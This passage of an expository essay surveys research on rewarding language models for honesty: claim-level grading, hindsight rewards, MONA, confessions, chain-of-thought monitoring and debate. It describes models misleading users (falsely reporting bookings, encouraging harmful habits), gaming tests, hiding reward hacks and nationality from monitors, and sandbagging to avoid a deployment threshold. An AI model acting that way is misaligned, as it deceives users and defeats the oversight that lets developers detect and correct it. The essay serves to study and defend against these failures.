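Most of the improvement came from checking the claims at all. Even the crudest reward, which failed an answer for a single unsupported claim, brought the share of fully supported answers to about 90%. Token-level credit added 6.4 percentage points over the better whole-answer reward on one test and 0.8 on the other. Answers also lost information under every method. With a smaller model, the untrained version had the best combined score for support and information on two of three tests.

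Other methods locate the fault without grading every claim. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* runs the model over its own answer twice, with and without the information that the checker used, and gives most of the credit or blame to the tokens whose predictions change most. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model identify the first faulty step in a failed solution and retry several times from just before it. Only the new text receives credit or blame. This method outperformed ordinary GRPO across a set of ten reasoning tests. When the model located the error well enough to leave an error-free start, its retries succeeded nearly twice as often.

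Retrying measures how much a step contributed to the final score, not whether the step is true. If a person scores the bridge answer higher because of its false claim about sources, retrying will correctly show that the claim raises the score, and training will reinforce the claim. Assigning credit to smaller steps in this way speeds up learning but leaves the incentive to deceive in place.

### Can anyone grade the pieces?

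The main objection to grading pieces of an answer is that each piece has to be judged. A program can check whether the answer to an equation is right, but it often can't tell whether the third line of the reasoning was a good idea. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, learned long chains of reasoning from rewards for the final result and its format. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its developers avoided process reward models, which score individual steps, partly because a model can learn to exploit those scores. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *R3L* that such reward models need costly human labels and often give unstable scores. Pressure on written reasoning can also teach a model to hide what it is doing.

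Grading mistakes do more damage when they punish true statements than when they let false ones pass. Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted their checker's labels on the financial test. When 20% of the wrong tokens went unpunished, the combined score for support and information fell from 53.6 to 48.7. When 20% of the correct factual tokens were punished instead, it fell to 33.2. A human review of 90 samples found that about 19% of the claims the real checker had marked unsupported were in fact supported.

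Zhang's survey of credit assignment examines 42 methods in detail, and 32 of them explicitly address intermediate steps whose correctness is hard to verify. Zhang also proves that a written record, however long, can be insufficient for judging a step. Suppose an agent's choice always matches a hidden coin toss, and the agent always succeeds. The record never includes a case where the choice and the coin differ, so it can't show whether one choice is better than the other. To find out, an experimenter has to restore the same situation, including any files or web pages the agent has changed, and try the alternative. A language model's opinion of the step is only a proxy until someone has tested it against such trials.

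*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a way to produce judgements using fewer resources. Small programs called probes read a language model's internal activity and estimate whether a name or number in its answer is invented. When a probe flags one, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it, and further probes grade the retraction or correction. These grading probes read the original model's internal activity, which should avoid the problem Soubki and colleagues found, where training changed what the readings meant. The method still depends on the original model having some internal sign that it is making things up.

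A grader can judge every claim correctly and still give a higher reward to an answer with a false claim than to one without. FactGRPO, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, includes a reward of S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. An answer with four claims, all true, scores 4/5, or 0.80. An answer with ten claims, one of them false, scores higher on this part of the reward, at 9/11, or 0.82. Adding true but irrelevant facts also raises the score. The full reward includes a language model's rating of relevance, but 36% of the trained model's biographies still contained irrelevant claims.

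Amatya and colleagues trained five such methods from the same eight-billion-parameter model and compared them on four tests. Apart from two comparisons on long answers, none was significantly better than the untrained model. Some were much worse, including two that lost about 25 and 18 percentage points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These results cast doubt on the published gains, which came from different models, tests and judges. They don't prove that the methods fail at full scale, because several of the reproductions used less training than the originals, including one with a tenth of the published amount.

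Grading claims one at a time also misses what an answer leaves out. In the bridge example, a model that found a conflicting date and didn't mention it would get full marks for every sentence it wrote. To discourage this, a reward has to cover completeness as well as accuracy. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) did this for customer-support agents by measuring how many of the claims in a human operator's reply also appeared in the agent's answer. The operators sometimes made claims that the available evidence didn't support, and an agent rewarded for matching those would learn to repeat them, so the researchers counted only the operator claims they could verify. But this reward didn't penalize the agent for omitting important facts that the operator had also left out.

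## Should reward cover one step, a conversation or its later results?

Even a reward that accounts for everything an answer says and omits can be given too early. If a shopping assistant claims that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, the customer may give the assistant a top rating and find out only when the television arrives. Some researchers would therefore delay the reward until the results are known. Others would score each step of an agent's work separately, because an agent rewarded for later results can also gain reward by preparing a deception in advance.

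### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a chatbot gives a false assurance that the user rates +8 but that later leaves them 10 worse off. Suppose also that a programming agent can make a set-up move, such as writing a test so easy that its code can't fail, which earns −1 now and an undeserved +5 later. An honest alternative earns 0 in each case.

| | Reward for this step alone | Reward for all results, if the grader finds out | Reward for all results, if the grader never finds out |
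|---|---|---|---|
| False assurance | +8 | 8 − 10 = −2 | +8 |
| Set-up move | −1 | −1 | −1 + 5 = +4 |

If the grader finds out, it subtracts the user's loss from the score for the assurance and withholds the undeserved 5 for the set-up move. If this happens with probability p, the average rewards are 8 − 10p for the assurance and 4 − 5p for the set-up move. Both reach zero when p is 0.8, so rewarding all the results discourages both deceptions if p is above 0.8 and encourages both if p is below 0.8. Rewarding the step alone encourages the assurance and discourages the set-up move, whatever p is. The choice therefore depends on whether the grader learns of the later harm. Harm that appears after the last reward affects training no more than harm that nobody discovers.

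An agent may also be able to change p. When p is 90%, the false assurance earns −1 on average. If the agent can give up 1 point to hide the evidence and reduce p to 40%, the assurance earns 8 − 1 − 4 = +3 on average. Long-range reward can therefore encourage concealment, which is itself a set-up move.

### Graders who cannot check in time

RLHF for chatbots usually scores one response at a time, so it resembles the first column of the table. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people who have to judge quickly. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human preferences, trained either on this kind of question or on general ratings of chatbots. A second model wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two easiest tests for each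 problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

The experimenters then paid 35 readers and ten engineering and computing students to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. They allowed ten minutes for each program and three minutes for each question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged right, before | Wrong outputs judged right, after |
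|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote wrong programs that were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

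The question-answering results need a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models had scored arguments about a passage without access to it. The model in training was given only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from that much text. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

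They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators often have limited information too.

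That reply is reasonable for some real graders, but it limits what the finding shows. Graders who can't tell whether an answer is right can reward little besides persuasiveness. The experiment shows that training on their grades can produce a model that fools people, but it is only weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. Waiting longer to grade the answers would not have helped either, because each answer was already wrong when the model gave it, and the evidence was in the passage. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

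### Users who rate too soon

Users often rate an answer before they experience its results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. The conversation ended before the user could turn up without a ticket, so the reward didn't account for that harm.

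Another scenario shows the opposite problem. Users were wondering whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Early messages that left out the dangers led to better ratings later, so training reinforced them. Williams and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic, but it has the same structure as the set-up move. Rating each message before the user acted would have removed the incentive to leave out the dangers.

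Researchers simulated therapy conversations in which some users were vulnerable, meaning they gave good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. The simulated users' backgrounds strongly hinted at gullibility or independence, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart than real users would be. Still, a developer who checked a small sample of conversations would probably miss the problem.

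The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations helped more in some scenarios, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation. Chandna and colleagues doubt the evidence on paid evaluators, but they accept that training on user feedback has since led real products to mislead people. Carroll worked on both studies.

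### Showing evaluators the results

A direct remedy is to ask for the rating later. Waiting for real results is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice is unethical, so *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the results instead. A chatbot knew the prices and features of three products, and a customer played by a language model had to ask about them. The customer decided whether to buy and then learned more about how the purchase had turned out. Only then did the language model choose the better of two such interactions, and RLHS trained the chatbot on these preferences.

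Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, as long as its results don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot can raise the customer's expectations of a television but can't change the television itself, so errors in the simulation make the reward less accurate without giving the chatbot a reason to lie.

They tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service twice, before and after learning whether what they had bought met their requirements:

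| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The first ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those could not tell which chatbot was misleading its customers. The training also had a small effect outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

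In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information. Hindsight ratings collected this way would miss the error when a chatbot wrongly said no product was suitable, because the customer would never find out that one was.

Another approach is to measure the false belief itself, before it does any harm. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this in simulated conversations, including one in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. After each of the seller's turns, a language model estimated what the buyer believed about the house's features, and the experimenters compared those beliefs with the facts. Because the measure covers every feature, it can detect misleading omissions as well as lies. It matched people's judgements of deception better than the existing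 measures it was compared with.

Models trained with RLHF deceived the listener at an average rate of 43%. Training over whole conversations with a penalty for deception produced a model that deceived 77.6% less than other instruction-tuned models. In the earlier example, such a penalty would apply as soon as the user believed the assurance, rather than only after the loss of 10. But the grader has to know the facts, like the judge that labelled the search agents' reports.

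### Rewarding each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach to later results. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Leaving out any discount for delay, the two methods credit the action at step t as follows:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T
- MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, T is the last step, and approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. An agent can still learn long plans, but training rewards only steps that look promising to the overseer. In the earlier example, the undeserved 5 never counts towards the set-up move. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the move as a trick, as long as it earns no extra approval.

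In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. A training method called MONA used the same rewards but did not credit the tests with the program's later success. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

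In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored nearly perfectly while the monitor found almost nothing. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply, so the rewritten text must have carried that information. In one case, the model described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

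The experimenters once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, but the model still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that the penalty therefore did not teach it to hide the information.

MONA does not address single-step deception. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot stop a chatbot from agreeing with a user's false belief to get a better rating. They would use other methods for that problem, and they advise developers to make steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate. The false assurance keeps its +8 unless the overseer foresees the harm and disapproves strongly enough.

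### When hindsight reopens the loophole

Farquhar and colleagues also reply directly to Liang and colleagues, accepting that hindsight can reduce flattery but arguing that it brings back the incentive for deception over several steps. To test this, they made the overseer's approval of the rewritten loan applications depend on the accuracy of loan decisions made by a frozen copy of a model. The model in training learned to express nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it.

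Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment has much the same structure, since a simulated customer acts on what the chatbot wrote and the result affects the reward. The outcomes differed because the final scores measured different things. The shopping score measured whether a television met the customer's needs, which was close to what the designers cared about, and the chatbot couldn't alter the television. The loan score measured the accuracy of a decision but not the discrimination that had produced it. Hindsight is therefore a good choice for advice whose results the user can check and the chatbot can't change, but a poor one for an agent that writes its own tests or can reach its goal by a forbidden route that the final score doesn't reflect.

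### What MONA costs

By design, a MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than one trained on all the results. In the loan experiment, the lost reward came from discrimination, so losing it was an improvement. The loss matters more when a strategy is good but nobody can see why. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues concede that learning such a move with MONA would be difficult or impossible, because the overseer would not have approved of it.

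They reply that the rules of Go define winning exactly, while most real tasks have scores that can be wrong. When a strategy that nobody understands earns a high score, it may be brilliant or may have corrupted the measurement, and people can't always tell which. They proposed MONA for systems more capable than those of early 2025 and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough.

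One compromise is to count the rewards from the next few steps and use the overseer's approval for everything after that. In an experiment with a small grid game where an agent could block a camera and then score twice, counting more steps made cheating more common, but it also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's approval was unreliable. Removing the incentive to plan ahead doesn't guarantee that a model won't do so, because a model that has learned to pursue some goal from other training could still choose a step for what it makes possible later.

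Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a trained model as the overseer in the same game. In the original study's data, an agent trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time. A MONA agent with a perfect overseer never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with a trained overseer also never cheated, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

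This is weak evidence about how much imperfect approval hurts performance, because that agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. It is also weak evidence of safety, since an agent that seldom completes the task may not have learned enough to cheat. Heath's overseer used one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating. The second model has to be trained on cheating that someone has already identified, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work without such examples.

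### Credit for each turn of a long task

Much of the recent work on long-running agents aims instead to help them learn faster. *Self-Credit* (2026), for example, addresses long tasks where the only reward is a yes or no for the final answer. In Zhang's survey, 31 of the core methods already dealt with agents, some of them alongside ordinary reasoning.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give credit to each search or page that brings an agent closer to the correct answer. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript so far, and the training program calculates how improbable the correct answer still seems to it. If d is this remaining gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, the basic credit for a call is

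log(d before the call / d after the call)

Reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. The total credit depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't raise it by making pointless searches. The full method also gives each call some of the credit for the next two, because a search may only list a page that the agent opens later. This weakens the protection against pointless searches. The final answer still earns its usual reward.

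On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, the results were:

| Model | Before training | Final reward only (GRPO) | With credit for each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| 30 billion parameters | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |

Accuracy also varied with how far ahead the credit extended. With the smaller model, it was 30.0% without this credit, 35.6% at the best setting and 28.9% at the longest range, probably because credit from loosely related later calls added noise. These were single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The method also needs a short answer that the developers already know.

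Other methods assign credit at several scales. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes a score for the whole episode with a score for each step, in proportions that depend on the probability the model assigned to its own response. It reports higher average success on household and shopping tasks than the methods it was compared with. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) passes credit from turn to turn, then adjusts it for individual tokens without changing the average for each turn.

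These methods credit individual turns, but unlike MONA, they don't limit an agent to short-range incentives. In Tao and colleagues' method, a call earns credit for what it returned, and the final result still counts. If an agent found a leaked answer key, the correct answer would become very probable, so the call that opened the key would earn a lot of credit. Farquhar and colleagues advise against deriving step rewards from outcomes because this can reward steps that the overseer would not have understood or approved.

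## The case for grading honest reports separately

Most of the methods above can reward a false statement when the model does well at the task. Some researchers would therefore keep the task reward unchanged but exempt one part of the model's output from it. This part can be a separate report, which the model writes after its answer and a grader scores only for accuracy. It can also be the chain of thought, if developers never reward or penalise what the model writes there.

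### What a confession earns

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a version of the separate report, called a confession, in December 2025. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, in which a message asks the model for a second output after it has answered. In this output, the model lists the instructions and constraints its answer should have met, including implied ones, analyses whether the answer met each of them, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and all the uncertainties are included, so an accurate admission of cheating raises the score.

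Each score applies only to its own part of the output. If y is the answer and c the confession, the update follows

E[ A_task · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) + A_honesty · Σₜ ∇ log π(cₜ | x, y, c₁ … cₜ₋₁) ]

where A_task comes from the grade for the answer and A_honesty from the grade for the confession. This is not the gradient of the two rewards added together. The answer affects how easy the confession is to write, so a true gradient would also credit the answer's tokens with the confession's score, and the model could then gain by choosing faults that are easy to describe. Leaving that term out resembles MONA, which gives a step no credit for later rewards.

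Suppose that, in the bridge example, a grader gives 0.9 to an answer with the false claim about sources and 0.6 to one without it. If admitting the false claim lowered the answer's reward by 0.5, a model that had made it would get 0.9 by denying it and 0.4 by admitting it. With separate rewards, the answer keeps its 0.9 either way, and only an accurate confession earns the second reward. But the false claim still raises the answer's reward by 0.3. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the method to a tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning himself in and also keep the proceeds.

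OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it 4.4% of the time. If that is a share of all attempts, as the definition suggests, the model failed to admit a larger share of its misbehaviour, about 9% if it misbehaved in half of the attempts. Most of these failures came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought.

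Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to list the behaviour as a failure, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already tended to say so or not to raise the matter.

One test seemed to show the opposite. It stated that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose. After training, the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. The omission matters because someone who learns only that the answers were wrong may conclude that the model couldn't do better.

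### Why admitting a fault might pay

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession's reward, and they don't assume that its grader is hard to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of passing with a trick, so the trick earns more reward on average. Even if denying the trick in the confession also fools the grader half the time, describing it earns more as long as the grader accepts the description more than half the time. The model can show how the trick works, and the grader then has to check only that one fault, which is easier than searching the whole program for faults.

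OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge, which graded both the answers and the confessions. The tasks asked for text with a set number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training went on, the judge missed more and more of the failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

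This is good evidence that a grader too weak to grade the task can still grade the confession well enough. But the task suits the argument unusually well, because a judge that can't reliably count every sentence may still be able to confirm a miscount in one of them. OpenAI also describes its experiments as limited in scale.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

The case for an ungraded chain of thought is that a model has no reason to hide its intentions if it is never penalized for stating them. However, ordinary training still reinforces reasoning based on task success. GRPO gives the reasoning the same advantage as the answer that follows it, so reasoning that leads to high scores becomes more common. Developers who leave the chain of thought ungraded only avoid judging its content.

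Much of the evidence for grading honest reports separately comes from training that didn't do so. Baker and colleagues reported in March 2025 that when training penalised a model for stating its intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without stating it. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks* replicates this with models of four and eight billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores for the options. They were instructed to ignore the leak, but using it earned more reward, and a language model penalised any reasoning that revealed its use. The models ended up using the leak almost every time, while a monitor that read their reasoning flagged almost none of it.

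Google has since reported a similar effect in a small training run of its own, which it analysed to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, the reasoning used 61% fewer terms related to hacking, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

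If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose about fourfold, from 11 to 46. Anyone who measured progress by the 61% fall in vocabulary would have thought that cheating was disappearing. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model talked about hacking at a roughly constant rate, which supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

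Anthropic has accidentally trained on its models' reasoning more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought), a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, and a separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples.

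Redwood Research thinks reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes were exposed, the chance that 100 random ones would include none of them is about one in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly have missed the smaller error. To catch the smaller one, Redwood Research suggests altering only the reasoning in a large number of episodes and testing whether the reward changes.

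Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but it doubts that these accidents are the main reason. It suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, so training the output also changes the reasoning. If so, hiding the reasoning from the grader is not enough to stop training from changing it.

### How credit leaks between the parts

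*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, which described two ways that a penalty on the output can affect the reasoning, also tested a remedy for each. Write r for the reasoning, o for the output and P(o) for a penalty that depends only on the output. The penalty contributes

E[ P(o) · ( ∇ log π(r | x) + ∇ log π(o | x, r) ) ]

to the update. The first term changes the reasoning directly, because reasoning that leads to an acceptable output avoids the penalty. "Reward targeting" deletes this term and leaves the task reward in place. The second term concerns only the output's tokens, but it changes weights that the reasoning also uses. "Mind and face" removes that connection by having one model write the reasoning and another write the output.

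The researchers tried both remedies in three settings and averaged each result over ten runs:

| Task | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting an answer that the model could find only in the checking program | Mentions of that program | The model still read the program but mentioned this less | Mentions returned and reward stayed high |
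| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | It mostly returned, with the same reward |
| Answering questions when only a hint gave the answer | Mentions of the hint | The model still used the hint but mentioned it much less | Mentions returned but reward fell almost to zero |

The researchers have since agreed that the polynomial task does not show concealment, because the unwanted behaviour was writing out the derivative and the model actually stopped doing it. In the two remaining tasks, a model hid something it was still doing, and the combined remedies worked well in only one of them. On the hint questions, each remedy alone kept the reasoning open but also lowered the reward.

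The effect can also spread to new tasks. In the experiments with leaked information, some runs penalised only the summary shown to the user. The models still learned to leave the leak out of their reasoning, and they did the same on tasks that weren't in training, including a medical test in which users held dangerous false beliefs about treatment. The published graphs are from the clearest of four runs, so they show that this can happen but not how often. The models also didn't need to reason in writing to exploit the leak. Earlier work found less concealment on tasks that a model can't complete without written reasoning, and neither set of results contradicts that.

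Confessions close one of the two routes, since neither the answer nor the confession gets credit from the other's score. The two still share weights, so a model that learns to mislead in its answers might start to mislead in its confessions. With the weak judge, however, the confessions became more honest while the answers became more deceptive. This is probably because the honesty reward countered any spillover from the answers, whereas an ungraded chain of thought has no such reward. If so, a report rewarded for accuracy may stay honest under training more reliably than ungraded reasoning, at least when the grader can recognise an accurate report.

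Barak and colleagues point out that a model's chain of thought might reveal a problem that its confession omits, because the model might answer the confession's questions honestly without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about. They also gave monitors confessions, chains of thought or both, mostly in tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many of these tests, monitors did worse with confessions than with chains of thought, although adding confessions sometimes helped.

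### A reporter with its own weights

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) also keep the reporter's weights separate from the main model's. They train the reporter as an adapter, a small set of additional weights that stays off while the main model answers. The software then turns the adapter on, and the adapted model reviews the answer and marks it pass or fail. Training the reporter can't change the main model's answers, so developers can make the reporter as suspicious as they like without making the main model less useful.

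Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter model that had learned to exploit a set of invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. Half of the test answers exploited a bias:

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary version of the model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

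The reviews often named the invented biases even though the adapter's training data did not contain them, so the reviewer must have drawn on knowledge in the main model's weights. The gap between 46.1% and 96.6% may overstate how much that knowledge helped, because the ordinary model had no training as a reviewer. Dietz and colleagues also trained each version only once and reported the best of several ways of asking for the review.

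False alarms would matter more in ordinary use. If only one answer in 100 exploited a bias, a reviewer with these error rates would flag about five clean answers for every bad one it caught.

Barak and colleagues hope that a model reports more accurately because it can consult the internal activity that produced its answer. Dietz and colleagues' results give this only mixed support. Their best version processed the answer again with the adapter on, which changed that activity. When they kept the original activity unchanged, overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%. This may be because the adapter could no longer learn which signs of misbehaviour to bring out as it read the answer.

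### When the checker is wrong

The judge in OpenAI's method has no label for what the model really did. If developers had such labels, they could penalise the misbehaviour directly. Because the method doesn't need them, developers can train confessions on all their ordinary tasks, so the model doesn't learn to confess only in situations that look like safety tests. But the judge then has to detect what a confession leaves out.

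Barak and colleagues' argument holds when the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. Suppose, however, that a program contains a subtle flaw that the model knows about. The judge accepts a report of "no problems" 97% of the time because it can't find the flaw, and accepts a true explanation of the flaw 90% of the time because the explanation is technical. Denying the flaw earns an average reward of 0.97 and admitting it earns 0.90, so training favours the denial. To verify a report of "no problems", the judge has to check the original answer, which is the difficult task confessions were supposed to avoid.

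*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied a related choice, using rewards for stating that a conclusion follows, or that a program is correct, whether or not this is true. Models bluffed less if they were better at producing evidence that a program could check. This fits the arithmetic above, in which honesty has to succeed more often than bluffing. It also suggests that the same reward can make one model more honest and another less so, depending on what each can prove.

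Giving a larger reward for serious admissions would help with the subtle flaw. If a confirmed admission earned 1.1 and a clean report earned 1, admitting the flaw would earn 0.99 on average and denying it 0.97. But if the judge is easily fooled, a model that had done nothing wrong could gain by inventing a fault. Developers could test for this with tasks where they already know whether the model misbehaved, and count both false confessions and false denials.

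A developer may also want to use the reports to penalise the answers. With confessions, that would bring back the choice in the bridge example between 0.9 for denying the false claim and 0.4 for admitting it. Errors in the reports would also affect the answers' rewards. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compared a penalty based on self-report with one based on behaviour, in programming tasks that allowed cheating. Late in training, both penalties kept cheating to about 1% of attempts. But the self-report method gave honest, successful solutions an average cheating score of 0.30, which lowered their reward by 0.6, while the behaviour-based method gave them an average score of 0.007. Honest successes made up 16.8% of attempts with the self-report penalty and 21.5% with the behaviour-based one, although a difference of that size over seven pairs of runs could be due to chance.

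## The case for rewarding the winner of a contest

A grader that can't find the flaw in a program may accept a false report of "no problems" more readily than a true admission of the flaw. Some researchers therefore propose training a second model to find the flaw and rewarding it when the grader rejects the first model's answer. When a single sender can lie without penalty, its messages are less informative if its interests conflict with the receiver's, but two rival senders can each gain by exposing the other's falsehoods.

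### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two copies of a model answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the copy that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither copy has to lie, because both may defend the same answer.

Such a game can let a weak judge check a very large claim. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice divides that half again, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, debates like this could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount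 of memory, however long it takes.

With human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a judge working alone accepts 80% of Alice's correct answers and 90% of her most persuasive wrong ones. Training then favours the wrong answers. If Bob's criticism lowers these figures to 70% and 30%, training favours the correct answers. But if it lowers both by 50 points, the wrong answers still earn more reward. The criticism has to lower the acceptance rate of wrong answers more than that of correct ones, in this example by more than 10 points.

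Irving and colleagues tried a small version with handwritten digits. Two players saw the image and claimed different labels, then revealed pixels one at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false label at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could switch. The players could not fake a pixel, and the experimenters chose which player would be honest. The result shows that honesty usually won in this game, but not that training would make players honest.

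### Arguments too long to check

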